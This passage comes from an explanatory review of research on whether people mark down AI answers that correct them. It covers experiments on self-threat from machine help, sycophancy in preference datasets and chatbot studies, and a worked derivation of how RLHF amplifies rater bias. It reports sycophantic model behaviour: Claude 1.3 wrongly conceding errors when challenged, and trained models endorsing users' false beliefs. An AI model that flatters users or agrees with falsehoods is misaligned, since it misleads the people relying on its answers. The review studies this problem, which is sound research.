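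Losing to a machine can also make people try harder. In two other experiments, researchers led people to believe that an artificial agent had done better or worse than they had. One experiment used a task that required suppressing an automatic response, and the other used an intelligence test. People who thought the agent had outperformed them did better afterwards, as long as they did not feel threatened by it or uncomfortable about it. So a machine can outdo people without threatening them, and a rater who reacts this way might welcome a correction.

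### Accepting a machine's help

Most people consult a chatbot for help rather than to compete with it, but help can also threaten people. Harari and Amir asked 761 full-time workers in the United States to imagine preparing a presentation for a client. The helper was either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor, and the workers imagined either asking for help or seeing a message pop up that began "Hey, let me help you with this." They then rated statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence", and the researchers combined the ratings into a score for self-threat.

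Unrequested help produced an average score of 2.76, compared with 2.10 for requested help. The difference is about half a standard deviation, which psychologists usually regard as a medium-sized effect. The averages for each kind of helper give a more complicated picture:

| Helper | Did the worker ask? | Self-threat | Willingness to accept the help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague | Yes | 1.83 | 6.24 |
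| ChatGPT | Yes | 2.37 | 5.43 |
| Colleague | No | 2.83 | 5.46 |
| ChatGPT | No | 2.70 | 4.91 |

ChatGPT was more threatening than Taylor only when the worker had asked for help. An unrequested offer raised self-threat by 1.00 when it came from Taylor and by 0.33 when it came from ChatGPT, which left no significant difference between the two. People may expect software to interrupt them but see a colleague's unrequested offer as a judgement on their work.

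Harari and Amir suggest that people find it less threatening to ask a colleague because colleagues trade favours, whereas nobody can return a favour to ChatGPT, but they did not test this explanation. Some participants may instead have felt that asking ChatGPT for ideas reflected badly on them, while asking Taylor did not.

A second experiment with 571 workers used an imaginary assistant built into PowerPoint. Self-threat averaged 2.47 when the worker asked for help, 2.93 when the assistant offered it and 2.84 when the assistant produced a draft presentation without asking. Offered help was no less threatening than the unrequested draft, even though workers could refuse the offer.

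People who felt more threatened were less willing to accept the help. In the first experiment, willingness was 0.42 lower for each extra point of self-threat. ChatGPT's unrequested offer raised self-threat by 0.33, so the threat accounts for roughly a quarter of the drop in willingness (about 0.14 of 0.52). Irritation at the interruption or a wish to stay in control could explain much of the rest. This estimate is uncertain because the researchers could not randomly assign people to feel threatened, and people who already disliked the idea of AI help may have answered every question more negatively.

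A rater who asks a chatbot a question has requested help, which suggests the milder kind of threat. A correction is less clear-cut. The user in the window glass example asked how fast the glass flows, not whether it flows. Answer A gives the help they wanted, while B also gives help they didn't know they needed, so it might feel more like the pop-up message. This is only an analogy, because neither of Harari and Amir's experiments included a mistake for the helper to correct.

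In *When AI-Based Agents Are Proactive*, Diebel, Goutier and colleagues (2024) studied a situation closer to being told by a machine that one is working slowly. They asked 92 people to imagine writing code with an assistant called CoCreator and taking longer than usual. In one version, the programmer admitted this to CoCreator and asked it to take over. In the other, CoCreator said it had noticed that the programmer was taking longer than usual and offered to take over.

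Participants then rated their agreement with statements such as that CoCreator made them feel they did things poorly. Their loss of what the researchers call competence-based self-esteem averaged 4.21 out of 7 when CoCreator raised the matter and 3.45 when the programmer did. Their satisfaction with the assistant was lower when CoCreator raised it, at 3.14 compared with 4.23. CoCreator also acted uninvited in that version, so the remark about slowness may not explain the whole difference.

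People who knew more about AI lost more self-esteem. Harari and Amir describe this as an effect of the AI's knowledge, but Diebel and colleagues measured the users' knowledge. If that result holds in larger samples, the people most familiar with chatbots may be more sensitive to being made to look less competent by them. The result is weak evidence, because 92 people is a small sample for comparing one group's sensitivity with another's.

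None of this shows that the machine's superior competence is the problem. The best evidence for that comes from *The Threatening Effect of Invoked Help from Highly Competent Intelligent Agents* (Adam, Diebel and Goutier, 2023), an experiment with 199 software developers. Unrequested help increased self-threat only when the assistant was more competent than the developer, so the interruption alone can't explain the threat.

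In a similar experiment with 135 people, Goutier, Diebel and colleagues (*Proactive and Reactive Help from Intelligent Agents in Identity-Relevant Tasks*, 2024) found that unrequested help was more threatening when the task was important to the user's identity. Tesser's theory predicts this. A physicist might mind being wrong about glass more than a pastry chef with the same mistaken belief would.

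### Losing rank or face

People can also resist a machine because it affects their standing among other people. *More to Lose* (SimanTov-Nachlieli, 2024) reports five studies on whether high performers are less keen on AI tools that everyone can use. In the first, 209 business students estimated people's weights from photographs. The researcher then gave them invented rankings, high for some and average for others, and asked whether an excellent AI should be available to everyone in the next round. About 24% of the "high" group said no, compared with 11% of the "average" group. One student explained, "I don't want the bad ones to be good."

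The second study, with 810 employees in the United States, separated rank from skill. Participants learned that they had got either 60% or 80% of their estimates right, and that the AI usually got 90.5% right. At both levels of accuracy, people who believed they outranked the others recommended the AI less strongly than people who believed they were average. Both groups were still fairly positive, with average recommendations of 6.88 and 7.49 out of 9, respectively.

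In a further study, SimanTov-Nachlieli asked 892 employees to imagine being programmers at a company that was considering an AI tool. When they expected the tool to change the programmers' ranking, the high performers liked it less than the average performers did, rating it 5.48 against 5.82 on a seven-point scale. When they expected the ranking to stay the same, the high performers liked it more, rating it 5.91 against 5.62. The AI was equally powerful in both cases, so its ability alone can't have put the high performers off, and they seem to have been worried about their colleagues catching up.

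This may help explain why experts resist algorithmic advice, but it gives little support to an exposure penalty. A rater comparing two answers about window glass loses no rank by choosing the better one. A lawyer paid to train a chatbot might well fear that it will help less able lawyers catch up, but that fear applies to the whole project and gives the lawyer little reason to favour one answer over another.

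People can also be less willing to rely on a machine when others will know about it. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, paid 220 people to identify what was in 50 blurred photographs. After each guess, they saw an AI's recommendation and could switch to it. They could win a $5 bonus for accuracy, and everyone had to join a short video call at the end to hear the result. Half also knew that the caller would review how often they had switched and compare this with the average.

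That prospect made people switch 4.5 percentage points less often, and their accuracy fell by 2.7 points. They were also 55% more likely to report feeling uncomfortable about the call, though they had no financial reason to care what the caller thought and would probably never meet him again. Switching meant giving up one's own answer for the machine's, so it resembles accepting a correction, and people passed up correct answers to avoid being seen doing it too often.

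Most raters have no such witness. Someone who clicks thumbs-up at home can concede that the chatbot was right about glass without anyone finding out that they believed the myth. Almog's result is therefore better evidence of whether people use AI advice at work than of whether they prefer it when they are alone. Any exposure penalty in private ratings would have to come from how people see themselves.

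### Taking criticism from a machine

A correction is a small criticism, and people may react differently to criticism when it comes from a machine. Marót, Palcsó and Szabó (2026), in *Source matters, AI anxiety less so*, asked 192 employees in Hungary to imagine receiving a performance review from their manager. Everyone read the same text, which contained praise for their reliability with deadlines and administrative work and an instruction to pay more attention to joint discussions and communication. Participants learned one of four things about how it was written: the manager wrote it, the manager used an AI's text unchanged, the manager reviewed an AI's draft, or the manager used an AI to polish their own draft.

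People reacted worse to the AI's review than to the manager's. On seven-point scales, their feelings about the review fell from 4.76 to 3.86, and their intention to correct the mistake fell from 6.02 to 4.43. They also expected a worse relationship with the manager and were less inclined to ask the manager for help. When the manager wrote the review and used AI only to polish it, people's reactions did not differ significantly from their reactions to a review the manager wrote without AI.

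These employees may have been annoyed with their manager rather than hurt by criticism from a machine. Someone who receives an unedited AI review learns that their manager didn't take the trouble to write one, and the effects were largest on the questions about their relationship with the manager. Marót and colleagues also asked how much people would brood over the feedback. The averages were 3.45 for the AI's review and 3.64 for the manager's, a difference well within chance. People might be expected to brood more over the AI's review if its criticism hurt their pride more.

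People seem to have found the AI's criticism easier to ignore, which is nearly the opposite of finding it painful. A rater who dismisses a chatbot's correction might still choose answer A because they found B unconvincing, and that choice would not show an exposure penalty.

### When machine work makes people more confident

In *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?*, Reich and Teeny (2025) showed people jokes, stories, poems and pictures, told some that an AI had produced them and others that a person had, and asked how confident they were that they could do better. Across 11 experiments with 6,801 people, participants were consistently more confident when they believed that an AI had made the creative work. If machine competence were especially threatening, they should have been less confident.

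In one experiment, people who read a little-known Robert Frost poem rated their confidence in writing a better one at 3.74 out of 7 if they thought an AI had written it, and 2.91 if they thought another survey participant had. In a different experiment, people wrote a caption for a cartoon after seeing one attributed to either an AI or a person. Those in the AI group thought their own captions were funnier than those in the other group thought theirs were, but independent judges saw no difference between the groups.

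Reich and Teeny explain this through social comparison. People generally think AI is less creative than they are, so comparing themselves with it is flattering. If so, the boost should disappear where people respect AI more, and it did. When people read a factual paragraph about rain, their confidence averaged 3.05 if they thought an AI had written it and 3.03 if they thought a person had.

The factual result matters more here because preference data includes many answers to factual questions. People were no less confident when they believed a machine had written the paragraph than when they believed a person had. This counts against the idea that machine competence is uniquely deflating, at least when nobody has made a mistake. However, the experiments ended in February 2025, and people's opinion of AI may have risen since. In a supplementary study, people became less confident when the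 researchers described the author, human or AI, as having more emotional depth, so an AI with a better reputation might raise people's confidence less.

Another of the experiments comes unusually close to testing whether people mark down work that is better than their own. Reich and Teeny showed 802 people a cartoon of a mouse pointing a revolver at a cat, with one of two captions. An earlier group had judged "Back up, cat" weak and "I have 9 lives. You have 6 bullets. Do the math, mouse" much funnier.

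| | Weak caption | Funny caption |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in writing a funnier one | 4.11 | 2.71 |
| Rating of the author's ability at humour | 3.35 | 5.13 |

The better caption made people much less confident in themselves, but they still gave its author more credit, whether they thought the author was a person or an AI. They could easily have defended themselves by belittling the author, but on average they didn't do this enough to cancel out their admiration. However, they had little reason to be defensive, because they had not yet tried to write a caption, few people base their self-respect on captioning cartoons, and nobody had told them that they were wrong.

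### From a feeling to a choice

The experiments can be connected to the Bradley–Terry model with one more assumption. Let t_A and t_B be the self-threat that answers A and B cause, and suppose that a rater takes k points off an answer's score for each unit of threat. The exposure penalty on B relative to A is then

c_B − c_A = k × (t_B − t_A)

If B causes one more unit of threat than A and k is half a point, B's share of the choices in the window glass example falls from 73 in 100 to 62. If people feel the threat but still rate B as highly as they would without it, k is zero and B's share stays at 73 in 100.

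There is reasonable evidence that t_B can be higher than t_A. Yaar and Erel, Diebel and colleagues, and Adam and colleagues all found that people felt worse about themselves when a machine beat them, remarked on a weakness or offered superior help unasked. There is less evidence on k, and it is mixed. People who imagined playing poker trusted a winning AI less, but students who lost to the robotic dog rated it about the same as everyone else did. People who read the funnier caption thought more highly of its author.

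Participants in these experiments each considered a single machine and said whether they would accept help, work with an AI again or support its introduction. None of them chose between two machines' answers to the same question. Someone might refuse to work with an assistant that makes them feel slow and still recognise its answer as the better of two. But a second answer could also strengthen the bias, because a rater can avoid an uncomfortable correction simply by choosing the other answer, while someone who receives only the correction has to accept it or argue with it.

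## How people rate answers that contradict them

People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, both in experiments and in the preference data that developers have used for training. The preference is often small, and several things could cause it. In most of the experiments, people discussed politics or a personal quarrel, so they had made no factual mistake that an answer could correct. Only a few results are from situations similar to the window glass example, where someone with a false belief chooses between an answer that corrects it and one that agrees with it.

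### Agreement in early preference data

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) tested five chatbots and found all of them sycophantic. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Because all five had learned partly from human feedback, the researchers looked for a cause in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset.

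They drew 15,000 comparisons at random from the part of the dataset that deals with helpfulness. GPT-4 then compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, which was more polite and which agreed better with the beliefs the user had stated. A feature φ scores +1 if answer A has more of it, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if the two are about equal. The researchers used these scores to predict which answer the rater had chosen:

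P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

This works like the Bradley–Terry model, with the difference between the two scores broken into 23 parts. Each α is the number of points one feature adds to or subtracts from an answer's score. Before fitting, the method assumed that any feature was as likely to put raters off as to attract them. The model correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices that the researchers had held back. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same dataset, predicted about 72%, so the 23 features seem to capture most of what a reward model could learn from these raters.

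Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences improved an answer's chance of being preferred more than any other feature studied. An answer that did this won about 56 in 100 comparisons against an otherwise equal answer. Truthfulness helped slightly less. In repeat analyses that left out some of the comparisons or features, matching the user's beliefs stayed near the top, but an authoritative manner sometimes ranked above it.

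An answer that wins 56% of comparisons has an advantage of 0.24 points. If answer A gains that much by accepting the window glass myth, B's share of the choices falls from 73% to about 68%.

An exposure penalty may account for little of this advantage, though. The feature covers preferences as well as beliefs, so it also captures good service, such as giving a vegetarian the recipe without bacon. The analysis also doesn't separate users who were right from users who were wrong, and it controls for truthfulness only as far as GPT-4 could judge it.

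### Separating users who were right from users who were wrong

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) made that separation in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They re-examined HH-RLHF, votes from Chatbot Arena, and a newer dataset called Community Alignment, for which people in five countries chose among four answers. They used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to identify users' claims, classify each as valid or not, and place every answer on a seven-step scale from strongly challenging the user to explicitly validating them.

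The researchers then subtracted how often raters preferred the less agreeable answer from how often they preferred the more agreeable one. This gap was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment. When users had made valid factual claims, the gap was about 14 points in the two older datasets, but raters were right to prefer agreement in those cases. When users had made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter because they generally like agreement.

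However, these averages include many comparisons between equally agreeable answers, which can't show whether raters prefer agreeable ones. The researchers also report how often answers failed to challenge a user's claim that needed correcting and how often they challenged a valid one. The rates in the table are calculated from these figures and show how often an answer with one of these mistakes beat an answer without it.

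| The answer's mistake | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wrongly agreed with the user | Won 58% | Won 55% | Won 50% |
| It wrongly challenged the user | Won 41% | Won 26% | Won 39% |

Wrongly agreeing with the user did not lower an answer's chance of winning, and in two datasets answers that did so won slightly more than half the time. Wrongly challenging the user lowered the chance considerably, most of all in Chatbot Arena, where the voters had written the prompts themselves. If raters had noticed every mistake and cared only about accuracy, both kinds of answer would have lost most of the time.

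An exposure penalty would produce this pattern, but so would honest error. Someone who believes that glass flows can't tell that answer A is wrong when it agrees with them, but can easily tell when an answer wrongly contradicts something they know to be true. A dislike of contradiction would also produce the pattern, as would any tendency for agreeable answers to be better written. In Chatbot Arena, the two answers usually come from different models, which may differ in much more than agreeableness.

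Community Alignment reports results on factual claims separately for its American raters, which helps a little. When two answers differed in agreeableness, these raters chose the more agreeable one about 60% of the time if the user's claim was false and 59% if it was valid. Raters who could tell the difference should have chosen the agreeable answer less often when the claim was false. The most likely reason they didn't is that many of them did not know it was false. Some may have known and preferred the agreeable answer anyway, but the figures can be explained without assuming that. The figure for false claims is a rough estimate because it comes from only about 125 choices.

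How users presented themselves also seems to have mattered. When Chatbot Arena users made an invalid claim but signalled that they were open to disagreement, voters preferred the more challenging answer by 3.5 points, perhaps because people who ask for a correction are readier to hear one. But in the same kind of conversation, raters still preferred agreement by 6.7 points in HH-RLHF and 4.1 in Community Alignment.

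All of these figures depend on a language model's judgement of who was right and how agreeable each answer was. The researchers also had two other models grade the older datasets. Each pair of models gave the same verdict on which answer was more agreeable, or whether the answers tied, only 54–61% of the time. Raters still preferred agreement on average whichever model did the grading, so the average is more trustworthy than the results for particular kinds of claim.

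### A persuasive falsehood against a correction

Sharma and colleagues also gave people a choice much like the one between answers A and B. They collected 266 misconceptions, about half from an existing test of truthfulness and a podcast about health myths, and the rest from GPT-4. An imaginary user stated each misconception, such as that the sun looks yellow from space, and asked what the chatbot thought.

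The sycophantic answer agreed that the sun is yellow, and said it looks white in photographs because NASA's cameras have filters that change its colour. The competing answer explained that the sun looks yellow from the ground because the atmosphere scatters blue light. The researchers made the sycophantic answers as persuasive as they could by generating 4,096 versions of each and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowdworkers without internet access judged each pair.

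Raters usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. The researchers describe the share of sycophantic answers that raters preferred only as "non-negligible", but these are clear cases of people choosing a false answer over a true one.

Embarrassment is unlikely to be the main reason, because the crowdworkers had not written the prompts. The study used independent labelling to test whether uninvolved people could tell a convincing falsehood from the truth. Honest error explains the results well, since a person who reads a confident story about camera filters and can't look anything up may believe it. Some crowdworkers may have held the misconceptions themselves, and so had some reason to feel uncomfortable, but the analysis doesn't separate them from the others.

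The experiment provides a useful baseline. If people who believe a misconception chose the sycophantic answer more often than uninvolved people did, the difference would be a first estimate of the effect of personal involvement. Part of that difference would still come from believers sincerely rejecting the correction because they were more confident it was wrong.

Sharma and colleagues also found that the wording of a correction can matter a lot, although they tested this only on the reward model behind Claude 2. The reward model preferred the sycophantic answer 95% of the time over corrections that gave no explanation, such as "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me." It usually preferred corrections that came with an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. If a study compared a bare contradiction with a long, friendly falsehood,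 raters might choose the falsehood because they wanted an explanation, and researchers could easily mistake that for wounded pride.

### Chatbots that disagree about politics

In most of the recent experiments, people talked with a chatbot and then said what they thought of it. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini by changing its instructions. They told the "objective" version to put accuracy ahead of agreement and to disagree respectfully when appropriate. Two versions were sycophantic, one mildly and one strongly. The fourth had no special instructions.

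In the first study, each of 200 people discussed three questions with one version of the chatbot: whether social media companies should moderate content more strictly, whether a four-day working week should become standard, and whether governments should ban single-use plastics. They then rated it on five-point scales. Compared with the ordinary version, the objective one scored 0.78 lower for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust.

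The objective version was also the most reliable of the four under pressure. In a separate test, where a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, the objective version ended up with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one. Participants had little chance to notice this difference in accuracy because they were discussing matters of opinion, so the results don't mean that they preferred a less accurate chatbot.

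Dislike of contradiction fits the low ratings well, but so does tone, since the instructions changed the chatbot's manner along with its willingness to disagree, and ratings for respect fell the most. Naveed and Fain say they can't tell these two explanations apart. A dislike of machines can't explain the low ratings, since all four versions were the same machine. Discomfort at being shown to be factually wrong can't explain them either, because nobody can be factually wrong about whether a four-day week should become standard.

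Their second study comes closer to a situation in which a chatbot exposes a user's weakness. Another 198 people wrote two emails, one complaining to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, then revised them after getting feedback from one of the four versions of the chatbot. People who got feedback from the objective version added about 15 words to their emails, compared with 7 for the mildly sycophantic version, so they do not seem to have ignored it. The final emails were about equally good in every group. The reported ratings of respect, satisfaction and trust come only from the political discussions, so they don't show how people felt about a chatbot that had criticised their writing.

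*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found a similar preference in political conversations, in a larger project of three experiments with 3,285 people, four topics and four language models. People consistently preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones that challenged their beliefs, and chose to interact with the sycophantic ones. They also saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

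A rater who thinks an answer is slanted has an honest reason to mark it down. But that perception of bias might also be a defence, since deciding that the chatbot is biased lets raters avoid concluding that they are wrong. The experiments don't show whether raters judged the chatbot biased before or after they rejected its answer.

Rathje and colleagues also found that sycophantic chatbots inflated people's belief that they were better than average in qualities such as intelligence and empathy. Agreement about politics can therefore change how able people feel, which is one step in the exposure penalty. But the penalty depends on people feeling less able when they are corrected, which this result does not show.

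Preference data can't separate the two. Suppose that A earns v extra points because it flatters the rater, and B loses nothing for correcting them. With a and b as the scores that the answers deserve on quality, the chance that the rater prefers B is

σ(b − (a + v)) = σ((b − v) − a)

The Bradley–Terry model also gives the right-hand side when A gains nothing and B loses v points, so B's share of the choices is the same whether raters reward flattery or penalize exposure. Distinguishing the two requires a third answer that neither flatters nor exposes the rater, such as one that explains how glassmakers made old panes without mentioning whether glass flows.

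Naveed and Fain's ordinary chatbot is the closest to such a middle option, and the sycophantic versions scored no better than it did. This suggests that disagreement lowers approval more than extra flattery raises it. But the ordinary chatbot matched the user's view 72–80% of the time on questions where a neutral model would have done so half the time, so it may already have gained all the approval that agreement can bring.

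Rathje and colleagues traced the effect of sycophantic chatbots on people's attitudes to a one-sided choice of facts, but the effect on enjoyment to validation. If contrary facts caused the discomfort, the choice of facts should have affected enjoyment more. Losing validation therefore seems to explain the result better than being shown wrong does, at least in politics, where people can usually find some facts for their own side.

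### Being told that one behaved badly

People may find criticism of their own conduct harder to dismiss. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined that they were in a dispute from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The researchers picked disputes in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each participant read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

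The table shows how much higher people scored on each seven-point scale when the reply or chatbot was on their side.

| | Imagined dispute, varied tone | Imagined dispute, varied source | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in its ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
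| Likelihood of returning to it | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |

The first experiment varied the tone, making some replies warm and informal and others neutral and machine-like. Tone did not significantly affect how people rated the quality of a reply, and they preferred approval in either case. This is the best evidence that a cold manner does not fully explain why people rate disagreement lower. Other aspects of tone could still matter, since a warm reply can sound preachy when it tells someone to apologise.

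In the second experiment, the researchers told some people that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, though the replies were identical. People rated the quality 0.64 lower when they thought an AI had written it, so they were biased against machines. But approval still raised the ratings substantially. People can evidently dislike machines in general and also prefer approval, but only the preference for approval would affect a comparison between two machine answers.

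Sincere belief explains more of the ratings. People who received a reply that took their side became much more convinced that they had been right, which gave them good reason to consider the reply accurate. Participants often described the sycophantic chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest". The criticism was also moral, so participants could reject it without feeling inferior, by concluding that the chatbot had different values or had misunderstood the situation.

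One result is harder to explain by sincere belief alone. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. Many people therefore seem to have accepted the criticism, yet on average participants gave criticism lower marks for quality. An exposure penalty would produce this pattern. But these are group averages, and the people who apologised may not be the ones who gave the low marks.

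The difference in ratings was smallest for real conflicts. This is weak evidence against the exposure penalty, since the penalty might also make people react more strongly to criticism of a real conflict than of an imaginary one, because only the real one reflects on them. But the real conflicts involved a whole conversation rather than a single reply, and some of the people discussing them may have been in the right.

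Cheng and colleagues had no neutral response as a baseline. They found that people often took supposedly neutral replies as approval, which makes it hard to design a reply that neither flatters nor corrects. Without a baseline, their results show how differently people responded to approval and disapproval, but not whether people were rewarding approval or punishing disapproval.

Onlookers seem to like agreement less than the people who receive it do. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) asked 877 people to read a conversation between a chatbot and somebody else, and found that sycophancy had three distinct parts: excitement, obsequiousness (excessive flattery and eagerness to please) and uncritical agreement. Readers thought better of chatbots that showed excitement and worse of those that seemed obsequious, while uncritical agreement had mixed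 associations. If agreement mainly pleases the person who gets it, labelling by people outside the conversation should weaken the preference for it. However, the two papers are only loosely comparable because they used different conversations and questions.

### Arguing back

Chat logs also provide evidence, because they show how users respond when a chatbot contradicts them on their own questions rather than on a task set by researchers. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) identified 1,777 conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, in which the chatbot clearly challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated and the user replied. Users pushed back after 20.5% of the challenges and 8.2% of the endorsements, meaning that they disputed what the chatbot had said, doubted it or simply insisted.

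An AI judge also assessed whether the chatbot's position was correct:

| | Chatbot judged correct | Chatbot judged incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Users who pushed back after a challenge | 19.3% | 23.8% |
| Users who pushed back after an endorsement | 7.2% | 12.2% |

Whether the chatbot disagreed with users made more difference (about 12 percentage points) than whether it was right (about 5). Users resisted correct challenges almost as often as incorrect ones, so they were not simply catching errors.

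Users might push back out of pride, but people also generally believe the positions they state, and so will think a challenge is mistaken whether or not it is. Pushing back is a poor sign of an exposure penalty, because someone who suspects that the chatbot is right has less reason to argue and might instead fall silent, change the subject or close the window. Users did leave slightly more often after a challenge, but people also leave when they have what they came for.

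The finding that correctness had little effect on whether users pushed back is also uncertain. A different AI judge assessed 144 of the challenges. Users had pushed back against 14% of those it considered correct (11 of 80) and 27% of those it considered incorrect (17 of 64). This difference could just about be due to chance, but it suggests users may be better at recognising valid challenges than the main figures imply. Also, many of the "incorrect" challenges were unwarranted objections or refusals, and someone who argues with a chatbot for refusing a reasonable request is not defending a mistaken belief.

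Huang's data are observational, so users who received a challenge may have differed from those who received an endorsement in their topics, their mood or how stubbornly they had stated their view. AI models assigned all the main labels. Huang also selected unusually clear challenges. In a random sample of 50 challenges, users pushed back against only 8–10%, close to the rate for endorsements, but the sample is so small that the true rate is very uncertain.

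The paper mainly tested whether AI models can imitate users, and one simulated user, based on a GPT model, failed to do so. It pushed back 27.1% of the time after both endorsements and challenges. It mostly objected when it judged that the chatbot was wrong, even if the chatbot was agreeing with the position the simulated user was supposed to hold. Some other models came closer to real people. A developer who replaced human raters with a simulated user like the GPT-based one would probably lose the honest errors of people defending false beliefs, along with any exposure penalty.

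### Accepting a correction

People often change their minds when a machine contradicts them. The best-known example comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), by Costello, Pennycook and Rand. More than 2,000 people who believed in a conspiracy theory described it to GPT-4 Turbo, along with the evidence that convinced them. The model then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

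This result is hard to reconcile with the view that people cannot bear correction by a machine. A conspiracy theory is a factual belief that can matter a great deal to the person who holds it, and the model told people directly that they were mistaken. If people always defended themselves against correction, their beliefs should have stayed the same or hardened.

Other experiments had similar results. The disagreeable chatbots that Rathje and colleagues tested made people's political attitudes less extreme and less certain, even though people thought those chatbots were biased. In Naveed and Fain's first study, people lost confidence in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the objective chatbot, compared with 3.6% with the ordinary one. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule, and those who started with a wrong idea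 found the rule five times more often when they received unbiased evidence. People can learn from evidence that they were wrong without anyone telling them so, which may make the correction easier to accept.

None of these results rules out an exposure penalty, because people can be persuaded by an answer without preferring it. In the political experiments, the chatbots that moderated people's views were the ones they liked less. In the window glass example, a rater might read B, stop believing that glass flows, and still choose A because B was unpleasant to read. Equally, they might be grateful for B and choose it.

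Timing may matter too. The people who believed in conspiracy theories had three rounds of conversation in which to raise objections and get replies. Someone comparing two answers usually decides after reading each one once, when the correction is still a surprise and their doubts haven't been answered. Preference data could therefore mark a correction as the worse answer even if it would have persuaded the rater by the end of a conversation.

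## How a bias in ratings becomes a habit of the model

If raters mark down corrections slightly, a model trained on their choices might become a little less willing to correct people, or it might almost stop correcting them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out the conditions for each outcome in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They study agreement with users' false beliefs regardless of why raters prefer it, so their results apply both to raters who feel shown up by a correction and to raters who share the user's false belief.

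### How training reweights the answers

RLHF maximises the average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. If training solved this problem perfectly, the result would be

π_β(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × exp(β × r(x, y)) / Z(x)

- x is the prompt and y is a possible answer.
- π_base(y | x) is the base policy: the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x.
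- π_β(y | x) is the probability that the trained model gives that answer.
- r(x, y) is the reward model's score for the answer.
- β is the optimisation pressure, and exp(z) means e^z.
- Z(x) is the average of exp(β × r(x, y)) over the starting model's answers. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Training therefore multiplies the probability of each answer by a number that grows exponentially with its reward. This can make a rare answer common, but it can't produce an answer that the starting model would never give.

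To see how much this matters, suppose that answer A now presents the window glass myth more persuasively, so that B, the correction, is only 0.3 points better instead of 1. On quality alone, B would win about 57 comparisons in 100. An exposure penalty of 0.4 leaves A ahead by 0.1, so raters prefer A 52.5% of the time. (These points are log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing.)

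If the starting model gives each answer half the time, the trained model's chance of giving A is σ(0.1 × β). Without the penalty, it would be σ(−0.3 × β).

| Optimisation pressure β | Chance of accepting the myth, with the penalty | Without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 52.5% | 43% |
| 5 | 62% | 18% |
| 20 | 88% | 0.2% |

At β = 1, the model repeats the myth that glass flows as often as raters preferred that answer. As β rises above 1, the model repeats it more often than that, until even a slight preference among raters leads the model to repeat it nearly every time.

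Values like 5 and 20 are not extreme. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) used penalty weights in its formatting experiments that correspond to β = 10 for direct preference optimization and β = 100 at the start of PPO. But real training usually stops well short of the perfect solution, so its effects should be smaller than the formula implies.

The penalty has such a large effect here because it puts A ahead of B. If B had kept its original lead of 1 point, the same penalty would have left it 0.6 points ahead, and training at β = 5 would have raised B's share to 95%, compared with 99% without the penalty. So a bias that does almost no harm when the correction is clearly better can decide the outcome when the two answers are close.

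### When agreement grows

Real models give many different answers to a prompt, with many different rewards. To deal with this, Shapira and colleagues define g(x, y), which is 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Their first theorem gives the change in how often the model agrees:

share agreeing after training − share agreeing before = Cov(g, exp(β × r)) / Z(x)

Cov is the covariance across the starting model's answers, which is the average of the product of two quantities minus the product of their averages. It is positive when answers that agree tend to have larger multipliers than the rest.

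This follows because the average of g after training equals the average of g × exp(β × r) before training, divided by Z(x). Subtracting the original average of g leaves the covariance divided by Z(x). In the glass example at β = 5, A's multiplier is exp(0.5), or about 1.65, and B's is 1. Z is then 1.32 and the covariance is 0.162, so agreement rises by 0.122, from 50% to 62%.

Because g is either 0 or 1, the change can also be written as

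p₁ × p₀ × (m₁ − m₀) / Z(x)

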